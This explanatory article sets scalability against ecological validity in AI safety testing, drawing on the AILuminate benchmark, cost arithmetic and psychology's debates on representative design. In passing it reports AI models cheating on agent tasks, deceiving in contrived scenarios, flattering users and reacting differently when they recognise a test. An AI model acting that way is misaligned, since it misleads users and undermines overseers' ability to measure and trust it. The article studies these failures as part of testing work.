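# Scalability and ecological validity in AI safety testing

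## What safety benchmarks hold fixed and what this saves

AI safety testing measures how often, and in what circumstances, an AI system behaves harmfully. A test might check whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, or whether a program that manages someone's files will delete the wrong ones. Developers, governments and outside firms run such tests, mostly before a system's release. Much of this testing relies on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, each set with a scoring rule. Testers can run the same benchmark on different models and compare their scores.

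Scalability and ecological validity tend to conflict in safety testing. Scalability is how easily testers can repeat a test over many cases, models and dates with comparable results. Ecological validity is how well the test conditions represent real use, so that the results hold there too. Benchmarks become scalable by fixing conditions that users vary, such as the wording of the questions, the language and the length of the conversation. If a system's behaviour depends on one of these conditions, and real use departs from the fixed value, the score may mislead anyone who takes it as a measure of behaviour in real use. Whether this happens is an empirical question whose answer may differ between conditions, and it is harder to settle than how much effort fixing the conditions saves.

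### One test case, from prompt to grade

AILuminate is a large safety benchmark for chatbots, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first version in enough detail that a reader can follow a single case from start to finish.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark tests a model with prompts, the text that a user would type. MLCommons hired suppliers to write prompts for 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice on health or law. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category. In some prompts, a naive user asks outright (the AILuminate paper's example is "How do I make a bomb?"). In others, a slightly more knowing user adds a cover story, such as saying that the request comes from an AI-safety researcher. Software sends each prompt to the model, collects one reply and passes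 both to a jury of judge models, which are language models that score another model's replies. The jury's verdict is either "violating" or "non-violating". MLCommons keeps the rule for combining the judges' verdicts secret, because a developer who had the jury could use it to filter a product's replies and get a perfect score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of pass-or-fail scoring in 79% of 210 safety benchmarks.

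The rest is arithmetic. The unsafe-response rate is the share of replies that the jury marks as violating:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

AILuminate grades a model by dividing the rate at which its replies violate the rules by a reference rate. To set the reference rate, it takes the two best-scoring small models whose weights anyone can download and uses the higher of their two rates. If 240 of a model's 12,000 replies violate the rules, its rate is 2%. If the reference rate is 1%, the ratio is 2 and the model gets "Fair", the grade for ratios from 1.5 up to 3. Higher ratios get "Poor", ratios between 0.5 and 1.5 get "Good", and ratios below 0.5 get "Very Good". Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, a rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 replies in 12,000.

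So the grade mostly compares a product with a reference system. As small open models improve, a product can drop from "Good" to "Fair" without any change in its behaviour, so the rate is more useful for tracking one model over time. But the rate is biased too, because the jury's designers tuned it to miss as few harmful replies as possible, and so it flags many harmless ones. The reference system's rate has the same bias, which partly cancels in the ratio, but Ghosh and colleagues still warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

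### Longer conversations and agents

A turn is one message in a conversation, and AILuminate is a single-turn test, which sends one message and scores one reply. Multi-turn tests also need a way to produce the user's later messages. A scripted test uses messages written beforehand and sends them in order, whatever the model replies, so a message can fail to fit the conversation. For example, "And how much of it would I need?" makes little sense if the model has just refused to give a recipe. In an adaptive test, a person or a simulated user (a language model playing the user) writes each message after seeing the last reply. This keeps the conversation coherent, but two models no longer receive the same messages, so a gap between their scores may come from chance differences between the conversations.

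Testing is more complicated for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or changing records, over many steps. Each test case consists of a task and a small simulated environment, such as a booking system with invented customers, and one attempt is called a run. The scoring rule has to cover what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Software called a scaffold passes instructions and tool results between the model and the environment. Everything runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where errors should do no damage. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, lists scaffold design and sandbox configuration among the additional things agent testers must decide.

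A current testing programme may use several of these formats at once. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security startup Gray Swan publishes the results of its own tests, lists 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often single-turn and multi-turn attacks get a model to help with chemical weapons. Another gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat.

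### What each fixed condition buys

| Fixed condition | Usual practice | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Every model gets the same sentences | Phrasing cannot explain a difference between two models |
| Mix of questions | A set number per hazard | Enough cases of each hazard to measure a low rate, and an average with a stable meaning |
| Language | One, often English | No translation, and only one language in which to check the judge |
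| Number of turns | One | One reply per case, and nobody has to play the user |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) | One text throughout, or none | The score belongs to a set-up that others can reproduce |
| An agent's tools and surroundings | Same tools, files and starting state | Testers can reset the world and run the task again |
| Judge | Same judge models, same rules | Thousands of verdicts without human raters, and one standard on every date |

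Of these, the judge probably saves the most labour. Ghosh and colleagues grant that human raters usually give the best verdicts, but say that rating every reply by hand "lacks scalability" and makes it hard to get repeatable judgments. They used three raters per reply when they collected human labels to train the jury. At that rate, one pass through the official test would need 36,000 judgments, or 600 hours of work per model if each judgment took a minute.

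Once a benchmark's fixed wording is public, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and the score will improve while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same. AILuminate therefore keeps its 12,000 official prompts hidden, offers developers a separate practice set of the same size, and holds more prompts in reserve. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private.

AILuminate also requires a company that advertises a result to sell the system with the same system prompt, weights and safety features it had in the test. If the company adds a new system prompt to a tested model, it must present the product as untested. The rule about system prompts is useful only if a system prompt can change the score.

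### The case for standard tests

Supporters of standardisation were reacting to sparse and inconsistent reporting of safety results. In 2024 Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, checked whether results on five established safety benchmarks had been published for 24 prominent models. No model had results for all five, and 13 had none. Developers who did report results used what the team called a "narrow and idiosyncratic set" of tests. The UK's AI Safety Institute had reported on five models without naming them, so outside evaluation was little help to the public. Kaiyom and colleagues held that public reporting of standardised evaluations "is vital for understanding the risks of language models", and they evaluated all 24 models on all five benchmarks and published the results.

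The five benchmarks differ in size and purpose. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias, and SimpleSafetyTests has 100 requests that nearly anyone would call harmful. HarmBench tests techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. AnthropicRedTeam collects 38,961 attacks that people wrote, some with a model's help. XSTest mixes safe and unsafe requests to catch models that score well on the other tests by refusing too much.

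A common test prevents developers from choosing tests that make their own models look safer. Its scores can be used to compare models even if they do not predict how often harm will occur in use, provided the fixed conditions favour no model over another.

Industry also wants to use benchmark results to decide whether to buy and deploy a system. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's single overall grade for people without technical training who face questions such as "Should I buy this system?" When the benchmark came out, Camille François of Columbia University called industry-wide benchmarks a step towards trust in an "often-fractured AI safety ecosystem" (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, for companies that want to verify an AI system before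 using it in critical operations. These companies are asking about deployment, and a fair comparison between models is not enough to answer that question.

NIST, the US standards agency, introduced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

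AILuminate has grown into a family of benchmarks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 test prompts and 109 models, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese. The safety test is still single-turn, and work on a standard for agents is under way. A companion benchmark adds jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. All 39 models that MLCommons ran it on did worse under attack than on the plain safety test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in the ordinary test, but safety fell for every model under adversarial prompts, so a grade describes a model's safety with the kind of user that the prompts imitate.

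### What it would cost to let the conditions vary

A benchmark of 1,000 prompts, each asked once in one language, requires 1,000 replies. Adding ten languages multiplies that number, and ten is a modest choice. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers. The number multiplies again with five wordings of each prompt, and again with conversations in which the user sends ten messages and the model answers each. Repeating everything five times multiplies it once more. Repetition is useful because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next.

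$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times 5 \times 10 \times 5 = 2{,}500{,}000 \text{ replies}$$

The number of replies understates the growth. A language model keeps no running memory of a chat, and to write each new reply it has to process the whole conversation again. Call one user message with its reply one unit of text. The first reply involves one unit, the second two, the tenth ten, and a conversation of *n* exchanges involves

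$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

units. For ten exchanges that is 55, against 10 for ten separate prompts. For twenty it is 210 against 20, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. The full design has 250,000 conversations and comes to 13.75 million units, where the original benchmark had 1,000. Caching, in which the provider stores the text it has already processed and charges less for it, removes part of this.

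Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) quotes $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken both. If a user's message is 100 tokens and a reply is 400, the simple benchmark costs about $32 on Opus and 17 cents on Flash. The full design costs about $163,000 on Opus and $990 on Flash, before caching and excluding the cost of any judge. On Opus, rereading makes up slightly more than half of the bill.

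A random sample of the combinations would be enough to estimate the average failure rate, at a small part of the cost of running them all. Running the full grid also shows where the failures occur, for instance that they cluster in one language after the sixth message, a pattern a small sample can easily miss.

Most published cost figures come from tests of ability, which use much the same machinery as safety tests. In 2022 HELM, Stanford's general benchmark for language models, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in providers' fees. Testing agents costs more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs many agents on shared tasks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was under $2 a run, but one pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and its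 set-up. Nearly all of the $40,000 paid for single attempts, and making eight attempts at everything would bring the total to about $320,000. Repeated attempts are useful because they show how consistent an agent is. On one customer-service benchmark, success was 60% on a single run but 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs.

Fixed tests can also be shortened more than tests of agents. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. The best comparable method for agents cuts computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But a safety test usually needs more than a ranking, and a subset of 100 replies will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 5,000.

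Public dollar figures for human labor are scarce. RE-Bench, which gives AI agents and human experts the same research-engineering problems, includes 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours of specialist time. Studies in which people act as the users also have recruitment and supervision costs.

Time and access also limit testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. Under such a cap, 1,000 replies may be feasible when 2.5 million are not, whatever the budget. Realism can also require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw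 sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and the rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

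## What ecological validity means

A fixed test saves replies and dollars but may lose ecological validity. Much of the vocabulary for describing that loss comes from psychology, where researchers have argued since the 1940s about whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory.

### Brunswik's cues and situations

The term "ecological validity" comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), who studied how people judge things they cannot observe directly. For instance, larger objects tend to be higher in a person's field of view, so this height is a cue to size. Brunswik defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the property being judged over a range of situations. A cue with a higher correlation deserves more weight in a judgement. Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, gives the example of two cues to a stranger's intelligence, forehead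 height and vocabulary level, of which vocabulary is presumably the better.

A benchmark score can also serve as a cue to how often a model behaves harmfully in use. The score's ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, is its correlation with that rate across many models. The correlation would be perfect even if every score were exactly half the true rate. Such scores would help in choosing between models but would be a poor way to predict how many people will be harmed.

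Brunswik's other idea, representative design, is closer to what people now mean by ecological validity. Psychologists knew that an experiment on 50 students supports conclusions about students in general only if the 50 are a fair sample, but they did not apply the same rule to the situations in which they put the students. Brunswik called this a "double standard" (Hammond, *Representative Design*, 1998), because researchers may generalise only to circumstances they have sampled. Hammond had earlier complained of a 1977 experiment in which 118 subjects all rated the same person, so any conclusion about how people rate others rested on a single case. A benchmark that sends thousands of different prompts under one system prompt has a similar weakness.

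Brunswik wanted the situations in an experiment to match a defined set of target conditions in the range of each variable, preferably its distribution, and also in the correlations between variables, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's conversations are long, a fifth are in Hindi, and the model fails only in long Hindi conversations. If length and language are unrelated, those conversations make up 4% of use. If all the long conversations are in Hindi, they make up 20%, and the failure is five times as common. A test that crosses every language with every length gives each combination equal weight, so it can be unrepresentative even with 2.5 million replies.

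Experimental psychologists objected that nobody can sample situations such as mazes for rats. Hammond answers that the sampler first needs a theory of the environment, to identify the variables that would change the result if ignored. Brunswik offered such a theory for mazes in 1939. In the mazes used at the time, one path always led to a reward and the other never did, whereas in nature a path usually leads to food only with some probability. Brunswik varied the probability and showed that it affected what the rats learned. Safety testers similarly cannot sample every feature of a conversation, so they have to work out which features change a model's behaviour.

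### How the meaning changed

Psychologists began using "ecological validity" in 1974 to mean the resemblance between an experiment and everyday life. James Jenkins urged colleagues to relate their work to the "ecologically valid problems of everyday life". Urie Bronfenbrenner inferred from other people's usage that they considered a study ecologically valid if it took place in a natural setting and involved everyday objects and activities. He found this too simple and instead defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment that subjects experience has the properties the investigator assumes it has. By that definition, a safety test lacks ecological validity if the tester assumes that the model is treating a message as a customer's when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

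Hammond objected that the term's meaning had been settled for three decades and that the new users either did not know it or ignored it. They had also merged two ideas that Brunswik kept separate, how informative a cue is and how situations are sampled. Twenty years later, Hammond found it somewhat ironic that psychologists who had dismissed representative design were now demanding it under the wrong name, without specifying which conditions an experiment should represent. Authors simply asserted that their experiments resembled the "real world", which Hammond called "an absurd concept".

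The newer meaning has prevailed, and Hammond's complaint about terminology now matters mainly to historians, but the complaint about unspecified conditions still applies. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers attribute ecological validity to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, and seldom define it. The paper advises researchers to name the particular context that interests them. This advice is sound for AI because a homework helper, a hospital's triage assistant and a coding agent have different users who make different requests. Nobody can judge whether a benchmark is ecologically valid until someone names the product, the users and the period.

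### Construct, external and face validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Suppose a "safety" benchmark counts refusals, and a model gets a perfect score by refusing everything, including a question about the safe dose of paracetamol. The benchmark has measured reluctance to answer rather than safety. Randomly sampling prompts from real use would not fix this, because the fault is in the scoring rule.

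External validity is whether a result holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. If American students rate a chatbot's replies about low mood as harmless, the result has external validity to the extent that it also holds for, say, Brazilian pensioners, or for students two years later. Ecological validity concerns only the conditions in which people actually use the system. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Kvavilashvili and Ellis divide it into representativeness (whether the study resembles everyday conditions) and generalisability (whether its results hold there). They consider generalisability more important, which leaves so little difference from external validity that they doubt whether psychology needed a separate term for ecological validity.

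Face validity is whether a test looks right to a non-specialist. A simulated hospital inbox might have plausible names, letterheads and typing errors, but give an agent an unguarded chance to falsify a patient's record in every run. If the agent takes the chance in 10% of runs, the measured rate is 10%. If such a chance comes up once in 1,000 tasks in a real hospital, and the agent behaves the same way there, it falsifies a record in one task in 10,000. The inbox looks realistic, but its selection of tasks is unrepresentative. Conversely, a spreadsheet of requests drawn at random from a product's logs looks nothing like a conversation, but may represent the product's use very well.

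Clinical psychologists call the realistic look of a test "verisimilitude". According to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, an overview of testing in schizophrenia, it rests on judgement rather than any empirical indicator. Surface realism is also a doubtful guide to whether results will generalise. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) identifies the meaning that subjects give to a situation as the important factor, and treats generalisation as an empirical question. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of this meaning is probably whether the model responds to the situation as a test.

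### The argument against fixed conditions

The case that fixed conditions make safety scores misleading has five steps:

1. Fixing a condition makes a test cheaper.
2. The model's behaviour depends on that condition.
3. In deployment the condition takes other values.
4. People read the score as a statement about deployment.
5. So the score misleads them.

Fixing a condition sometimes saves very little. A tester who picks one of five wordings at random for each of 1,000 requests pays for the same 1,000 replies as a tester who uses one wording, and the only extra work is writing the other four. Fixing a condition saves more when varying it would require long conversations or human testers. Even when the saving is small, a fixed condition can make the score misleading. Step 1 explains why testers accept that risk, and where Step 1 doesn't hold, they can vary the condition instead.

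A difference between test conditions and real use might not change a model's behaviour. If a model refuses to give a bomb recipe as reliably in the tenth message as in the first, a single-turn test of that request gives the same result as a ten-message one. The difference could also affect all models equally. If translation into Hindi doubled every model's unsafe-response rate, an English test would understate the rates in Hindi but rank the models correctly. Only experiments on each condition can show whether either is true.

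Some deployments closely resemble single-turn benchmarks. For example, a company that uses a model to sort incoming English emails sends it one message under one system prompt and reads one reply. The usual criticism that these benchmarks leave out multi-turn conversation doesn't apply to this use.

A developer who runs the same 1,000 prompts after each update may only want to know whether something has broken. Published grades such as AILuminate's are harder to defend on the grounds that they serve only this purpose, because buyers care about how the system behaves after they buy it.

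Even if nobody disputes the premises, the conclusion does not specify the size or direction of the error. A score that overstates harm by a tenth is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

### Two averages of the same behaviour

Let *x* stand for a complete set of conditions, such as a question about medicines, in Spanish, as the eighth message of a conversation, under a pharmacy's system prompt. Let *f(x)* be the model's unsafe-response rate under those conditions. A benchmark averages *f(x)* over its own mix of conditions, *q(x)*, and deployment averages it over the mix that users produce, *p(x)*:

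$$S_{\text{test}} = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{use}} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the error of a benchmark score that someone reads as a forecast:

$$S_{\text{use}} - S_{\text{test}} = \sum_x \big[p(x) - q(x)\big]\,f(x)$$

The error is zero if *f(x)* is the same under every condition or if the two mixes match. It can also be zero by luck, when the conditions that the benchmark underrepresents are as dangerous on average as those it overrepresents. The error is large when the test omits conditions that users often produce and in which the model does unusually badly. If the test covered every condition, testers who know the deployment mix can correct the score by weighting each condition's result by its prevalence in deployment. They can't do this for conditions where *q(x)* is zero, because they have no results to weight.

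Take two invented models. Model A is unsafe in 1% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, and model B in 3% of short ones and 6% of long ones. If a share *L* of conversations is long, their overall rates in per cent are

$$S_A = 1(1-L) + 20L = 1 + 19L \qquad\qquad S_B = 3(1-L) + 6L = 3 + 3L$$

The rates are equal when 1 + 19*L* = 3 + 3*L*, so *L* = 2/16, or 12.5%.

| Share of long conversations | Model A unsafe | Model B unsafe |
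|---|---|---|
| 0% (a short-only test) | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 1.95% | 3.15% |
| 12.5% | 3.375% | 3.375% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

In a test with only short conversations, model A looks three times as safe as model B. But if 30% of a company's customer conversations are long, A would produce 67 unsafe conversations per 1,000 and B would produce 39, so B would be the better choice. Adding long conversations to the test does not guarantee a better choice. In a test with equal numbers of short and long conversations, B looks more than twice as safe as A, but A would be safer for a company with only 5% long conversations.

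The share of long conversations also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. If short conversations have two messages and long ones have twenty, then at the crossover 12.5% of conversations are long, but they contain about 59% of all messages. Someone who took the 59% from a product's logs and compared it with the 12.5% threshold would wrongly conclude that B was far safer.

### Stress tests and forecasts

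The two-model example concerns a forecast, which estimates how often a behaviour will occur in actual use. A stress test looks for the worst behaviour that anyone can provoke. In the same notation, a forecast estimates the average of *f(x)* over *p(x)*, while a stress test searches for the largest value of *f(x)*. The mix of conditions, *p(x)*, does not affect the stress test's result, because a bad case counts in full however rarely users produce it.

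In the invented example, a stress test would find 20% for A and 6% for B, so B would rank ahead regardless of what customers do. For a company with few long conversations, that ranking is wrong about average harm. It may still be the right basis for a decision if the harm in long conversations is much more serious.

A stress test that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible, but one that finds none proves less, because the testers tried only some of the conditions and a more skilled or patient attacker may try others. A low average failure rate also doesn't rule out a rare but terrible failure. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a benchmark of 12,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, while a product with 100 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times daily.

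People misread the results of both adversarial tests and tests on ordinary requests. If researchers got a model to describe a poison after 300 attempts, that is not evidence that ordinary users often receive such descriptions. Similarly, a 0.1% unsafe-response rate on ordinary requests is poor evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

### The defence of artificial tests

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics of artificial experiments often misunderstand their purpose. Many experimenters want to test a theory's predictions about what should happen in the laboratory, not to generalise from the laboratory to the world. An artificial finding can also be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

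Mook's best-known example, which Banaji and Crowder (1989) quote at length in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, a wire mesh one with a rubber nipple and a warm cylinder covered in terry cloth. Wild monkeys never encounter either, but the infants' attachment to the cloth mother counted against the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them. Harlow could draw this conclusion without claiming anything about how often monkeys in the wild choose cloth.

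Much safety research looks for counterexamples to general claims. Suppose a developer believes its training has removed a model's willingness to deceive. Testers build a contrived scenario in which deception is advantageous, and the model deceives. The developer's belief is then false, even if no customer would ever create that scenario. Whether customers would create it affects only how much harm will follow.

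Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, went further and argued that realism can make a test worse. Chow's example is a motorway that is wet either because it rained or because someone washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the motorway but don't help, since someone could have washed them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but they suggest that it rained. By the same reasoning, a realistic request for a bomb recipe cannot show whether a model refuses because it understands the danger or because it reacts to the word "bomb", since it would refuse either way. A harmless question full of alarming words would distinguish the two explanations, even though few people would type one.

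Banaji and Crowder were criticising a movement to study memory in everyday settings. They agreed that lifelike methods with generalisable results are ideal, but if researchers had to choose, they preferred contrived methods that yield general principles to lifelike methods that yield none. One of their examples of a lifelike method that yields none was a study of memory for real traffic accidents. Only 13 of 500 cases were usable, and the researcher had no control over what drivers and witnesses had originally seen. They argued that real situations vary so much that a result from one may not hold in another.

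Their favourite success began with a very artificial experiment, which showed that people can hold fewer words in immediate memory if the words take longer to pronounce. Other researchers reasoned that Welsh children should therefore score lower than English children on the digit-memory part of intelligence tests, because the Welsh names for digits take longer to say. Field studies confirmed this. The researchers could make a correct prediction about schools because a controlled experiment had identified a cause.

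Control can prevent a misleading comparison between models A and B. Suppose that A's customers have long conversations 5% of the time and B's customers 50%. Records of actual use would show unsafe rates of 1.95% for A and 4.5% for B. Both figures are realistic, but they make A look safer even though the rate for B's customers would rise to 10.5% if they switched to A. The records mix differences between the models with differences between their users, and giving both models the same conversations removes the differences between users.

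Kvavilashvili and Ellis reply that Banaji and Crowder attacked a position that hardly anyone held. Ulric Neisser, the movement's leading figure, wanted experimenters to study "variables that are ecologically important rather than those that are easily manageable", and he never proposed abandoning the laboratory. On that view, the dispute is about which conditions a controlled test should include, and a benchmark can control ten-message conversations as tightly as single questions.

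They also point out that control does not guarantee generalisation. Psychologists can trust the finding that spaced practice beats crammed practice because, after the first experiments with nonsense syllables in 1897, others found the same with school spelling lists and with postal workers learning to type postcodes. Few laboratory findings had passed such checks, and Kvavilashvili and Ellis held the researchers responsible for carrying them out. Banaji and Crowder accepted that laboratory principles need testing outside the laboratory. The successes of laboratory research therefore support using artificial tests followed by field checks, but are weak support for relying on an artificial test alone.

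A tester who answers the charge of artificiality with Mook's defence, that no generalisation was intended, cannot then advertise the score as a measure of safety in use. Hammond thought the two camps in psychology had reached an impasse on whether to generalise at all, and asked authors and editors at least to make their position clear. Benchmark publishers could do the same by stating what a score is for.

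An artificial test can still support a conclusion about real use if the tester knows whether its conditions are easier or harder than the real ones. A model that gives dangerous advice in a bland single-turn test will probably also do so under pressure, and one that withstands a month of expert attacks will probably withstand casual attempts by an ordinary user. Passing an easy test or failing a very hard one is much less informative about ordinary use. The weakness of this reasoning is that testers often have to guess which conditions are harder.

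### Which safety questions need a representative test

| Question | Representative test needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many of a product's users will get dangerous medical advice each month? | Yes | The answer is an average over actual use |
| Which of two models is safer for a company's customers? | Usually | The ranking can depend on the mix of conditions |
| Has an update made harm in use less common? | Yes | It may help in the tested conditions and hurt in others |
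| Can the model give working instructions for a nerve agent? | No | One confirmed success settles it |
| Do longer conversations cause more unsafe replies? | No | The tester has to vary length and hold the rest constant |
| Has an update changed the replies to a fixed set of prompts? | No | The question concerns only those prompts |

If one model is at least as safe as another under every condition that users produce, its average failure rate will be no higher, whatever the mix of conditions. A company can then choose that model without knowing how its customers behave. Testing every condition is expensive, but testing a few very different ones may show whether the ranking ever reverses.

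Testers still need to think about deployment when the table's answer is "no". An attack that requires retraining the model is a danger if anyone can download the weights, but irrelevant to a service that offers only a chat window. A stress test therefore needs conditions that someone could bring about, however rarely they occur. Likewise, an experiment on conversation length may find an effect in English that is absent in Hindi.

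Some decisions need both kinds of evidence. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer may want to know whether it can encourage self-harm and how often it will do so among millions of users. The developer can use the first finding to identify what to fix and the second to help decide how many staff should review conversations. If a failure could kill thousands of people, a developer may reasonably act on the stress test alone, because nobody can estimate its frequency with much confidence before it has happened.

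## Fixed prompts

Most safety benchmarks give every model the same prompts. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% used a fixed set of test data. Fixed prompts can make a score misleading in three ways. A model may respond differently if the same request is reworded. The benchmark's mix of requests may be very different from what users send. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the prompts as a test.

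### Wording

Rewording harmful requests seems to have little effect on a model's average score, but it changes which requests get a harmful reply. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks and sent each to five models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each form had an average unsafe-response rate between 8% and 13% across the models, and no single form drew the most unsafe responses from every model.

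Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 55 of the 370 requests in their original wording. Another 48 got a safe reply in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form, which brings the total to 103, or 28%. Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in another form. The models also refused reworded versions of some harmless questions that they had answered in the original wording. This happened with 6% to 18% of 250 questions, depending on the model.

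Chance does not explain these changes. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, at the setting that makes replies least random. The text of the replies still varied, but no request went from safe to unsafe.

Whether the original wording understated the danger depends on how the score is used. As a forecast, it was fairly accurate. If users chose among the five forms equally often, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would be 10.2%, compared with 14.9% for the original wording. The original wording also overestimated the rate for two other models and underestimated it for the remaining two by at most 1.2 points. These averages make the models look somewhat safer than they are, because rewording removed part of the harmful meaning from some requests, especially the indirect ones.

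In a stress test, the 28% matters more, because an attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work. That figure can only rise as testers add wordings, so it means little unless testers also report how many they tried.

Testing one randomly chosen wording of each request is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but finding the requests that fail only in some wordings takes more replies. In this experiment, testing one wording per request caught on average 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five wordings, and testing three caught 85%.

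### Answer format and instructions

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because software can mark them without a judge model, but chatbot users mostly read free text. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked five models matched questions in both formats. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
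| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU), for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format even changed the models' ranking on sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided sycophancy in 42% of multiple-choice answers and GPT-5.2 in 57%, but in free text Opus scored 75% and GPT-5.2 60%. One possible reason is that the multiple-choice version lists the flattering answer as an option. The scoring also differed, with software extracting the chosen option in multiple choice and a judge model assessing the reply in free text. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure and does not claim that the models became safer. The judge was probably not lenient in general, because scores on exam knowledge fell in free text.

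Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, also found that the answer format could sharply increase unsafe replies in most of the 14 models tested, and that a safety instruction greatly reduced them in several of the more capable models. A product's system prompt can contain such an instruction, which gives some support to AILuminate's rule that a result applies only to the system prompt tested. Answers can also depend on who is asking. Gringras cites an experiment in which five models gave less information about the same clinical case to a patient than to a physician.

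The judge model also has a fixed prompt, and its wording can matter at least as much as that of the requests. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge model. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these versions, compared with 6.8% to 20.0% across the five forms that Zhou and colleagues used. Rephrasing the instructions without changing their structure produced an average swing of 10.8 points across six models.

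If the testers use the same judge for every model, the ranking may stay the same when the judge's instructions change, but absolute rates are more likely to change. For instance, a few words in the judge's prompt may determine whether a product meets AILuminate's 0.1% threshold for the top grade.

### The mix of questions

Even if wording made no difference, a benchmark could still cover the wrong things or cover them in the wrong proportions. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only predefined risks, using predetermined triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of known risks. Only seven do anything else, such as looking for kinds of failure that nobody had predicted.

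The 79% of benchmarks that rely on pass-or-fail rates count every failure equally. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

For the proportions, Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction. They multiply the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of such requests in real use:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

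The example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges. The last column of the table shows the formula's results.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
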